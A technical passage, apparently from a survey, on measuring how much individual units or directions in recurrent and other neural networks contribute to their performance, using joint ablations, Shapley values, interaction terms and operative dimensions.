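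The recurrent neurons can also learn the task alone, though less reliably. Without the special neurons, 35 of 50 networks learned it, compared with 49 of 50 that had them. The successful networks in both groups were about equally accurate. According to the paper, the one collapse occurred because that network's recurrent neurons had come to depend on the special ones during training.

To test this idea, the study removed the special neurons partway through training and then let training continue. None of 13 networks failed when the neurons were absent from the start, but two of 13 failed when they were removed after five passes through the data. One of those two reached an accuracy of 0.995 when trained without the neurons from the start, but only 0.530 when they were removed after five passes. This example fits the explanation, but the difference between two failures and none is too small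 to establish it. The frequency of collapse is also uncertain, since one case in 20 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 25%.

### All 64 subsets in a transformer

Six neurons have only 64 subsets, so researchers can test them all. Shilov and colleagues did this for the six neurons that help a transformer choose the word after "an". They used 100 prompts and the same keep-only test as for the full set. The table gives the average divergence from the model's original predictions, where 0 means no change.

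| Neurons kept, out of the six | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except the strongest | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest alone | 0.68 |
| The strongest and the layer-5 neuron | 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |
| All except those two and the layer-12 neuron | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron recovers most of the effect by itself, but removing it from the full set changes almost nothing. Its interaction with the layer-5 neuron is about −0.6, counting lower divergence as better performance. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

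The strongest neuron is in the last of the six layers, so removing it can't change the activity of the other five at that word. They must already have been supplying enough support, although later layers may also have responded. This inference is rarely possible in recurrent networks, because most hidden units can influence one another at the next step.

At least one group in the transformer was not redundant. This group copies names and terms from earlier in the text, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

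## Dividing the gap from joint ablations

Knowing that two units interact doesn't tell us how much of the predictive gap to credit to each. Two main methods give every unit a single number, and both need many experiments in which researchers ablate several units at once. One method fits a formula that predicts the results and derives each unit's credit from its coefficients. The other averages each unit's effect over all the combinations of units, using fixed rules for sharing the credit.

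### Fitting contributions to lesion data

The first approach is the performance prediction algorithm, which Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin published in *Who Does What?* in 2000. They describe each experiment with a vector $m$, which has a 1 for every intact neuron and a 0 for every lesioned one, and a score $P_m$, the performance as a fraction of the intact network's. Each neuron has a contribution $c_i$, and the absolute values of the contributions sum to 1. The predicted performance is $f(m \cdot c)$, where $m \cdot c$ is the sum of the intact neurons' contributions and $f$ is a smooth function that never decreases. Because $f$ can be nonlinear, the formula can describe a network that tolerates damage up to some point and then fails suddenly.

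The best $c$ and $f$ are the pair that minimises the average squared error over all $2^N$ lesion patterns:

$$E = \frac{1}{2^N} \sum_m \big[f(m \cdot c) - P_m\big]^2$$

In practice, the algorithm uses a small training set of patterns and alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Start with random contributions, scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1.
2. Hold $c$ fixed and fit $f$. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the measured scores, and a spline smooths it.
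3. Hold $f$ fixed and fit $c$. Treat the formula as a single artificial neuron with inputs $m$, weights $c$ and output function $f$, train it to output $P_m$, and rescale the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Aharonov-Barki and her colleagues first tried this on a recurrent network of ten neurons, built by hand to be difficult. It had redundant neurons, feedback, and a switch that let neurons 2 and 3 together change how neuron 8 responded. They measured performance as the activity of neuron 10. They trained the algorithm on 64 of the 1,024 possible damage patterns, some light and some very heavy. On 230 test patterns, its predictions correlated with actual performance at 0.998.

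Single lesions missed neurons 4 to 6, which were involved in redundant interactions. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to neuron 9, which had no effect on performance. The algorithm avoided both errors and also detected the slight effect of feedback from neuron 10.

To measure how localised a task is, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the contributions by its largest possible value:

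$$L = \frac{\mathrm{std}(c)}{\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}}$$

This localisation index is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if one neuron makes the entire contribution. It was computed for three recurrent networks evolved to control simulated agents searching for food, all of which relied on a "command neuron" that switched the network between modes of behaviour. The index was 0.56 for a controller with a position sensor, whose motor neurons contributed almost nothing beyond driving the agent. It was 0.35 and 0.47 for two controllers that also used feedback from their motor neurons as a form of memory. The predictions again correlated with actual performance at 0.99 or higher.

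The formula can't reproduce the results for the four-unit network, though, where A and B are copies and C and D work only together. Keeping B alone gives 0.6 bit and keeping C and D gives 0.4 bit, so B would have to contribute more than C and D combined. But keeping A, C and D gives 1.0 bit, while replacing either C or D with B gives only 0.6 bit, so C and D would each have to contribute more than B. Both conditions can hold only if B's contribution is negative, which is impossible because restoring B alone improves performance.

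Aharonov-Barki and colleagues expected that some networks would need very large training sets. Here a larger set wouldn't help, because no $c$ and $f$ fit the data. The algorithm would return a compromise that depends on the lesion patterns in its training set.

### The Shapley value

The second approach comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Applied to a network, it starts with every unit ablated and restores them one at a time in some order. Each unit gets credit for the improvement when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all $n!$ orders:

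$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(S_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi})\big]$$

where $S_i^{\pi}$ is the set of units restored before $i$ in order $\pi$.

No other division meets all four of these conditions, known as axioms:

- The values add up to the predictive gap, measured from the all-ablated network (efficiency).
- A unit that never changes performance, whatever else is intact, gets zero.
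- Two units that are interchangeable in every combination get the same value.
- If a performance measure is the sum of two others, each unit's value is the sum of its values on those two (additivity).

The proof is set out for neural networks by Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*. It begins with the simplest kind of network, one that works only if every unit in some set is intact. The axioms leave one way to share its performance: the units in the set get equal parts and the rest get nothing. Any other network's performance is a weighted sum of such simple cases, so additivity fixes its values too. For the four-unit network, the sum is

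$$v(S) = 0.6\,[\text{A}] + 0.6\,[\text{B}] - 0.6\,[\text{A and B}] + 0.4\,[\text{C and D}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the named units are all intact. Unit A gets 0.6 from the first term and loses half of 0.6 in the third, which leaves 0.3. C gets half of 0.4, which is 0.2.

Averaging over orders gives the same answer. A is restored before B in half of the orders, where it adds 0.6 bit. In the other half, B has already added that 0.6 bit, so A adds nothing. C adds 0.4 bit when D has already been restored, which also happens in half of the orders.

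| Unit | Leave-one-out drop | Add-one-in gain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Localisation index | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 1.0-bit gap. For the index, each column is first divided by its sum. The drops and the gains both make the network look fairly localised, but in opposite pairs of units. The Shapley values give four units similar shares. A claim that a network is concentrated or distributed can therefore depend as much on how researchers measured the contributions as on the network.

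Shapley values are additive, and the loss on a text is the average of the losses on its characters, so a unit's Shapley value for the text is the average of its values for the characters. Researchers who save the loss on each character can therefore calculate separate values for different kinds of sentence without running more ablations. They can use these values to check whether a flat pattern comes from averaging over inputs that rely on different units. This also works for accuracy, but not for perplexity, which isn't an average over cases.

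### Sampling the orders

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) applied the Shapley value to lesion experiments in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*. They called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis and tested it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and on data from experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

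*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016), a study of stroke patients, describes three ways to obtain the values. If a network is small enough, researchers can measure all $2^n$ combinations. If they have results for only some combinations, they can train a model to predict the rest. If the network is large but easy to ablate, they can sample random orders.

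The second way matters most in biology, where researchers can't choose their lesions freely. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) used it to reanalyse experiments on the roundworm *C. elegans*. They had results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs of neurons, and their model explained 65% to 80% of the variance. They argued that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because errors tend to cancel in the average. That is true if the errors are unbiased, but a model that misses an interaction will make the same error in every combination where the interaction matters, and averaging won't remove it.

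The units of an artificial recurrent network can be ablated in any combination, so sampling orders is usually the better choice. Each order takes $n$ runs and gives one measurement for every unit. According to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), earlier versions of the analysis needed the performance under every combination of ablations, or an estimate of it, while new variants could handle evolved controllers with up to 100 elements.

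For an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units, 1,000 orders would take 1.3 million runs, about 1,000 times as many as ablating each unit once, and the estimates would still be noisy. In the four-unit network, A adds either 0.6 or 0 bit, with equal probability, so after 1,000 orders its estimated value has a standard error of about 0.01 bit, which is small enough for a value of 0.3 bit. If 1,300 units shared a 1-bit gap evenly, each would have a value below 0.001 bit, and an error of 0.01 bit would be more than ten times as large. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

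Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation needed for convolutional image classifiers, which are feedforward. They removed filters in random order, fixing each at its average output, and found that removing about 10% of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3 ruined its accuracy. They therefore stopped removing filters in each order once accuracy fell below a threshold and gave the remaining filters zero credit for that order, which avoided more than 90% of the runs. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, this second shortcut reduced the number of samples to 8.7% of what ordinary sampling needed. The analysis of Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

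Stopping early is safe only if a badly damaged network stays equally bad when it loses more units. Recurrent networks don't always behave like this, so a researcher who stops at the first collapse can miss later changes. The Italian agreement networks' performance fell to chance and then well below it as more units were ablated, and one pruning method made Mamba-2's perplexity far worse at 10% pruning than at 30%.

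### A network that plays Space Invaders

The network that Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved to play Space Invaders shows how much the two kinds of ranking can differ. Twelve of its 19 neurons are inputs and six are outputs, one for each action, leaving one neuron in between. The "do nothing" neuron, which has the self-connection, is number 0. The network receives two frames of the game at once, so it can detect which way a laser beam is moving without memory. It is barely recurrent, and a result from it may not hold for a network that depends on its hidden state.

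Fakhar and Hilgetag describe their lesions as exhaustive, but only the single lesions were. For joint lesions, they sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 orders of the connections, about 70,000 combinations in total. The neurons alone have 524,288 possible combinations. They scored each sampled combination by the average of 16 games.

| | Single lesions | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful neurons | Inputs −1 and −9 | Neuron 0 |
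| Neurons that hinder the network | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most helpful connection | 0 to itself | 0 to itself |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Minor importance | Strongly negative |

Both methods rank the same connection as most helpful but differ on almost everything else. Fakhar and Hilgetag compared both rankings with a separate measure, the change in correlations between neurons' activity after each lesion. This measure agreed with the single-lesion ranking but was unrelated to the Shapley values. Using it as a check would have made a researcher more confident in the single-lesion ranking.

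They conclude that single lesions gave biased results. The case is strong for the connections, because single lesions identified the self-connection but did not reveal that the network needs it only to counteract the input from −4.

The case is weaker for neuron 0 itself. Silencing it does no harm in the otherwise intact network, so its high Shapley value must come from networks in which other neurons were silenced too. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the value to the neuron's self-connection. But silencing the neuron removes both the self-connection and the input that the self-connection counteracts, and they had shown that losing both is harmless. The single lesion therefore correctly showed that the working network does not need neuron 0.

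Their interpretation of the values also needs adjusting. They say that the values sum to the network's average score of 337, so a value of 80 accounts for 23% of its performance. The values actually sum to the difference between 337 and the score with everything lesioned, and even an agent that acts at random scores 148 in this game.

### Contributions over time

A single Shapley value for each unit can hide when the unit matters. In their later study of a 36-unit echo state network, Fakhar and colleagues compare such a unit to a cellist who plays one brilliant solo but otherwise doubles the rest of her section, so her overall value would be mediocre.

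Their step-by-step contributions avoid this problem because they are Shapley values calculated separately for the output at each step. By the efficiency property of Shapley values, the 36 contributions at each step must add up to the output, and they did.

A simpler test used the method to recover the contributions of 30 sine waves to their sum. When the sum was left unchanged, each contribution was identical to its wave. Doubling the sum doubled every contribution. Passing the sum through tanh distorted each contribution in a way that depended on all the other waves, so the contribution no longer matched its own wave or the tanh of that wave. Every unit in a tanh network also passes its combined input through tanh.

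In 2025, Dixit and colleagues extended the idea to outputs of any shape. If a network produces an image, each unit's contribution is also an image, and the contributions add up to the network's output. They applied the method to networks ranging from small feedforward classifiers to Mixtral, a language model with 56 billion parameters. In Mixtral, they found components that specialised in particular languages.

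### Regularisation and hub units

Dixit and colleagues found that training small feedforward networks with L1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, concentrated the computation in a few hub units. The penalty pushes weights towards exactly zero, so it favours solutions that use few connections.

Dropout, another form of regularisation, has a different effect. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to a convolutional network that classifies faces, randomly switching off half of the filters at each training step. The filters' Shapley values were closer to zero than in a network trained without dropout, and removing the most valuable filters did less damage. Even so, removing the top 30 of the network's 2,976 filters destroyed its performance.

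It is less clear whether L1 regularisation produces hubs in recurrent networks. An LSTM cell can hold a number for many steps without help from other units, which might make hubs easier to form. A simple recurrent network has to rebuild its hidden state through $W$ at every step, so a penalty on those weights could interfere with its memory.

### Averaging over damaged networks

When ablated units are restored in a random order, the number of other units still ablated when a given unit returns is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. About half of the weight in that unit's Shapley value therefore goes to networks missing at least half of the other units. With 1,300 units, fewer than 1% of orders restore a given unit when ten or fewer others are missing. Most of the measurements come from networks that nobody would use, running in states that never occurred in training.

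The connection from −4 to 0 in the Space Invaders network has a large negative value, but an engineer who cut it to improve the score would gain nothing. Cutting it has no particular effect on the working network because the self-connection already cancels its influence. The negative value comes from networks in which the self-connection has also been cut.

The replacement value also matters more here than in single ablations, because ablating hundreds of units at once can move the hidden state much further from normal. The Shapley value then partly measures how well a unit works when its input from the other units is abnormal.

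There are two good replies. First, badly damaged networks often contribute little to a unit's value. If performance has already collapsed, restoring a single unit adds about zero, so the value comes mainly from lightly damaged networks. This allowed Ghorbani and Zou to stop early, though the pattern doesn't hold for networks that drop below chance. Second, ablating a redundant unit has no visible effect unless its backups are also missing. In the four-unit network, A's contribution appears only in combinations without B, so any method that gives A credit has to include some damaged networks.

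Neither reply shows that a random order is the right way to weight the combinations. Kaufman and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to methods that minimise prediction error because its axioms lead to a unique answer. But those axioms are conditions for sharing the gap fairly. Fairness matters less to a researcher who wants to know what will happen if one particular unit fails, which the leave-one-out drop measures directly.

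### Copies and keep-only tests

Shapley values don't show which units are copies. Suppose a second network has four units that work independently and simply add 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bit. Its Shapley values are the same as those of the original, but ablation has different effects (in bits lost):

| Network | A ablated | A and B ablated | C ablated | C and D ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copies, C and D synergistic | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
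| Four independent units | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same point for two AI models that always give identical responses. Either model is enough on its own, but each gets a value of one half, so a positive value doesn't show that a model adds anything the other lacks.

Units that duplicate one another also split the credit. If 100 units all supplied the same 0.6 bit, each would have a value of 0.006 bit. A researcher who ignored every unit with a value below 0.01 bit would discard all 100 and lose the 0.6 bit.

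*MinShap* (2026) proposes a framework based on Shapley values for handling redundancy. Applied to the modules of a network, it assumes that if restoring a module to a working set has no effect, restoring it to a larger working set has no effect either. Units C and D violate this assumption, since C adds nothing to A alone but adds 0.4 bit to A and D together. According to the paper, strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or reorganisation after ablation can cause such violations. Recurrent networks are likely to have all three.

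The ranking can also be a poor guide to which units to keep. In the four-unit network, it puts the two copies first, as the add-one-in gains do, so keeping units in ranked order takes all four to reach full performance, when three would be enough. A high value means that a unit is useful on average across many combinations, but the units kept in a keep-only test have to be useful together.

The experimental evidence for Shapley rankings comes mostly from removing the top units. In Inception-v3, removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. For individual image classes, removing filters by Shapley value also did more damage than removing them by leave-one-out drop. The evidence about keeping units is more limited. The face classifier trained with dropout still worked after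 losing almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, but well over 1,000 filters remained, so this is weak evidence about small sets.

### Reporting interactions as well

Researchers can recover much of the missing information by reporting interactions alongside the values. For a pair, Keinan and colleagues take the Shapley value of the two units treated as one, then subtract each unit's value when the other is ablated. This gives −0.6 for A and B and +0.4 for C and D, the same as the interactions in the intact network. Every pair of the four independent units scores zero, so the two networks in the table can now be told apart.

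Averaging over damaged networks makes single values hard to interpret, but it also means the averaged version can detect redundancy that tests of the intact network miss. In a network with three copies of A, for example, every pair has an interaction of zero as long as the other units are intact. Suppose a researcher merges two of the copies and calculates Shapley values. The merged unit and the third copy get 0.3 bit each. When one of the original pair is ablated instead, the other shares the 0.6 bit with the third copy and also gets 0.3. The pair's interaction is therefore 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.3 bit.

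The computation required grows quickly, however. The 51 connections in the Space Invaders network form 1,275 pairs, and Fakhar and Hilgetag reduced their sample from 1,000 orders to 100 to make the calculation manageable. They then looked for paradoxical effects only among pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary and directly affected how many such effects they found.

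Kaufman and colleagues went beyond pairs by calculating a coefficient for every possible group and keeping only the largest coefficients. For the four-unit network, this gives the equation used above to derive the Shapley values, in which four terms describe all 16 combinations exactly. They applied the method to five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, using measurements for 21 combinations and predictions for the other 11. This reduced 32 possible terms to six, and one gene appeared in all six. Another gene had a Shapley value of 4% of the total but appeared in none of them because its credit came from many tiny effects. The method needs a measured or predicted result for every combination, so it suits only small networks.

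## Counting units or counting directions

Every method so far takes the single hidden unit as the thing to count, and that choice can decide whether a network looks concentrated or distributed. Suppose a network stores one yes-or-no signal $s$, either +1 or −1, by setting each of 64 hidden units to $s$. The output layer averages them and answers yes if the result is positive:

$$y = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} h_i = s$$

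Zeroing any one unit reduces the size of the output by 1/64 and changes no decision. All 64 contributions are equal, so the effective number of units is 64.

The hidden state is also a point in a 64-dimensional space, and in this network it only ever moves along one line. The direction of that line is $u = (1, 1, \dots, 1)/8$, a vector of length 1. To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

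$$h' = h - u(u^\top h)$$

Here $u^\top h = 8s$, so the subtraction removes $s$ from every unit and leaves nothing. The code is spread across the units but lies along a single direction.

The units do not have to be exact copies. If each one also carried independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4, a single unit would give the right answer 60% of the time, 16 units 84%, and all 64 about 98%. In this kind of flat pattern, one signal is spread over many units. Performance now depends on dozens of them, but removing $u$ still erases the signal.

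A count of one direction is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, removing the direction changes all 64 units, so it is as large an intervention as ablating them all. Second, one direction is always enough to decide between two answers at the output layer. The choice between "greet" and "greets" depends on the difference between two scores, each a weighted sum of the hidden units. Removing the direction given by the difference between the two sets of weights makes the network give the same form the higher score every time, however it stored grammatical number. A choice among 87 characters can use at most 86 directions. Counting directions is more informative about the recurrent computation, where the state must carry information from one step to the next.

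### Rotating a linear network

If the state update is linear, the units themselves are an arbitrary choice. Take a network with

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t, \qquad y_t = V h_t$$

and let $R$ be a rotation, which $R^\top$ undoes. The rotated state $g_t = R h_t$ follows

$$g_t = (R W R^\top)\, g_{t-1} + (R U)\, x_t, \qquad y_t = (V R^\top)\, g_t$$

This is another linear network with the same number of units and different weights. It makes the same predictions as the original at every step, because each $R^\top$ cancels the $R$ before it.

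If the 64 units belonged to such a network, one rotation would turn $u$ onto the first axis. Unit 1 would then hold $8s$ and the other 63 would hold zero. The effective number of units would fall from 64 to 1 without changing the network's predictions. Other rotations would give values in between.

A linear system's state can be stretched and skewed, as well as rotated, without changing the system's behaviour, provided the weights change to match. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, an early-1990s paper by Albertini and Sontag, cites the classical result that, apart from degenerate cases, a linear system's behaviour determines its weights only up to an invertible change of variables. Skewing alters which directions are perpendicular, so even the effect of removing a direction can depend on the coordinates.

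### What the nonlinearity fixes

A tanh network can't be rotated like this. The rotation would have to satisfy $\tanh(Rz) = R\tanh(z)$ for every input $z$, and ordinary rotations don't. For example, rotating $z = (2, 0)$ by 45 degrees and then applying tanh gives (0.89, 0.89), while applying tanh first and then rotating gives (0.68, 0.68).

Albertini and Sontag's *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* covers networks that update in discrete steps and have no constant offsets. It proves that with an activation function like tanh, for almost all choices of weights, two such networks with the same input-output behaviour have the same number of units and the same weights, up to reordering the units and flipping their signs. There are $2^n n!$ such changes for $n$ units, or 384 for four. None of them affects what zeroing a unit removes, so unit contributions no longer depend on arbitrary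 axes.

The theorem excludes networks in which two units have identical input weights, because its conclusion can fail for them. If two tanh units always have the same value and their outgoing weights are equal, doubling the outgoing weights of one and setting those of the other to zero leaves every prediction unchanged but moves all the credit to the first unit.

ReLU units can be reordered without changing what the network computes. They can also be rescaled by dividing a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes both changes for feedforward networks, and both work in recurrent networks if the recurrent weights are adjusted to match. LSTM gates fix the axes because they multiply each coordinate separately. Suppose the forget gates keep cell A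 and erase cell B. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate mixes A with B, so no pair of gate values can keep one and erase the other.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Features are then more likely to line up with single units, though the paper stresses that they often don't. Grammatical number did line up with single cells in an LSTM, but a tanh network can equally well spread one signal over 64 units. The nonlinearity makes "the contribution of unit 12" well defined, but unit 12 may still not be a meaningful part of the computation.

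The axes also matter only to the extent that the network uses its nonlinearity. Tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, so a network whose units all receive inputs that small is practically linear, and rotating it would hardly change its predictions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea for layered networks with ReLU or softplus units, and argues that hard tasks cause privileged axes because they force a layer to use its nonlinear units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), a study of feedforward networks, found that the basis matters but that networks can reach the same accuracy with different bases.

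### Operative dimensions

In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), Krause, Cook and colleagues set out to count the directions that trained recurrent networks rely on. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on each of two tasks. One task was to add up whichever of two noisy signals a context cue indicated, and the other was to produce a sine wave of a given frequency.

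Fewer than ten directions accounted for over 95% of the variance in the networks' activity, but when Krause and colleagues rebuilt the recurrent matrix $W$ from its singular vectors, adding the largest components first, they needed nearly all of them. A component's size was also a poor guide to its effect. In one network, adding the 61st component sent the activity for one of the two choices to the wrong endpoint.

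They therefore ranked directions by their effect on the network's next state. Removing a direction $a$ of length 1 from the recurrent matrix gives

$$\hat{W} = W - a(a^\top W)$$

At each of more than 100 states that the network passes through during the task, the method finds the direction $a$ whose removal changes the next state most, then the next most damaging direction perpendicular to it, and so on. It then weights each direction by its effect and extracts the main directions, called the operative dimensions, from the whole collection.

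If $r$ is the units' current activity, removing the direction $a$ changes the next state in proportion to $a(a^\top W r)$. The change is largest when $a$ points along the recurrent input $Wr$ and zero when $a$ is perpendicular to it. The method therefore finds the directions in which most of the recurrent inputs at the sampled states lie. Krause and colleagues also applied a corresponding procedure to the rows of $W$, which determine the patterns of activity that produce recurrent input.

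| Task | Largest components of W | Operative dimensions (columns) | Operative dimensions (rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the relevant signal | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

These are the numbers needed for "original performance", which Krause and colleagues set generously at four times the full network's error. (The figures for the largest components come from one example network per task.)

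A network that uses 15 directions still needs all 100 units, because each direction can involve every unit. The weights take less storage, though, since a matrix built from 15 directions needs 3,000 numbers instead of 10,000.

The network performed poorly in one context when using operative dimensions estimated from the other, but fairly well on one choice when using those estimated from the other choice. It evidently used different parts of its connectivity for the two contexts and the same parts for both choices, which the contributions of individual units did not reveal.

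However, the result depends on which states the researchers sample and how many. Directions performed much worse when they were estimated from random states instead of states the network visits, or from too few states.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* describes a position-tracking network of 512 neurons in which counting only a few components can miss part of the computation. With $W$ rebuilt from its five largest components, the agent still earned over 75% of its rewards. The agent needed at least 224 components to exceed 99%, and more than 128 to handle speeds outside the training range. The smaller components correct errors in the position estimate that arise when the speed changes.

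The figure of 224 comes from ranking components by size. Krause and colleagues' networks needed 88 of 100 components under the same ranking, so 224 doesn't contradict their figure of 15. The number of directions of activity is a better comparison. Keeping the 15 directions with the greatest variance was enough for over 99% of rewards at the usual speeds, but new speeds required more than 35. Variance was an unreliable guide to importance here as well, because one pattern that was nearly essential to the agent on unmarked trials accounted for only 4.1% of the variance.

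A researcher can also derive directions from the weights by a fixed rule, instead of estimating them from activity. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, did this with the Schur decomposition, which rotates the state so that the recurrent matrix becomes a set of blocks with one-way couplings between them. In a 72-unit tanh network that replays a sequence, removing all the couplings among the weaker blocks left accuracy at 100%, while removing those from the weaker blocks to the strongest ones lowered it to about 64% (chance is 50%). But in networks trained to produce sine waves, removing the couplings among the weaker blocks ruined the output. A fixed rule for choosing directions therefore doesn't show in advance which ones a network's performance depends on.

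### Codes that neither count captures

Some recurrent networks store several items along the same directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs of six sizes to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order. GRUs of every size learned the task, with accuracies from 95% to 100%.

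Csordás and colleagues first guessed that the network keeps each position in the sequence in its own set of directions. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned the rotated coordinates to positions. They then chose positions at random, each with a 50% chance, copied the coordinates of all the chosen positions from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with exactly those symbols changed. They also tried assigning coordinates to pairs of neighbouring symbols, this time changing only one symbol in each sequence. The table gives the share of edits that worked:

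| Hidden units | Separate directions for each symbol | Separate directions for each pair | Layered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the layered code, a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines its size. To replace the symbol at position $j$, the researchers added

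$$s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

to the hidden state, where $e$ is a learned vector for each symbol and $s_j$ is a learned scale for the position. The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives it back as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves the next symbol on top. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

A unit with the value 0.354 can store the digits 3, 5 and 4 at three different decimal scales. Ablating the unit erases all three, and there is no second direction that could separate them. Counting either units or directions would therefore give one, even though the unit stores three items.

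The search probably didn't miss separate directions in the small networks, because it found them in equally small GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs and so can't peel off layers. The layered edits also worked in the large networks, which do have separate directions, so their success alone would be weak evidence. Together, the two results are strong evidence that the small networks use layers instead of separate directions.

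The largest network is good evidence for counting units. Its gates close sharply at different positions, so each symbol ends up in its own group of hidden units, which can be found without a rotation. The 64-unit network, however, closes all its gates gradually and together. Whether to count units or directions can therefore depend on the size of the network, even when the task and architecture stay the same.

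Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, later found a variant of the layered code in the 128-unit LSTM from *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, which was trained on English. Each speech sound's contribution to the state still shrinks with its position in the word, but its direction also turns.

Edits to one sound that aimed to turn a real word into an invented one worked 72% of the time when the vectors both shrank and turned, 63% with the original layered formula, and at most 17% with separate directions. Turning helped mainly from the fourth sound onwards, where the vectors' sizes are too similar to tell positions apart. However, adding turning to the original formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. These results come from a single trained network.

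### Fitted directions and fixed units

There are infinitely many directions, so a search can find one that fits its sample and little else. Testing directions on new sequences helps, but the position-tracking network shows that these should include unfamiliar kinds of input. Random directions are a weak control because almost any fitted direction will beat them. In a 64-dimensional state, a random direction captures on average 1/64 of the squared length of any given signal.

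Hidden units exist before anyone analyses the network, so a researcher who ranks them can overfit the ranking but can't adjust the units. Deleting a unit removes a row and a column of $W$ and leaves a smaller network, whereas removing a direction from a tanh network generally leaves every unit in place.

Explaining a behavior with units doesn't always take more components than explaining it with learned directions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, that produce subject-verb agreement. The sets of neurons they found were about 100 times smaller than equally good sets of coordinates taken just after a linear map had mixed the neurons' outputs, where the axes are no longer privileged. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons recovered nearly all of the model's preference for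 the right verb, which matched the results from learned directions. Learned directions also reproduce the model's activity only approximately, leaving an error that researchers can't interpret.
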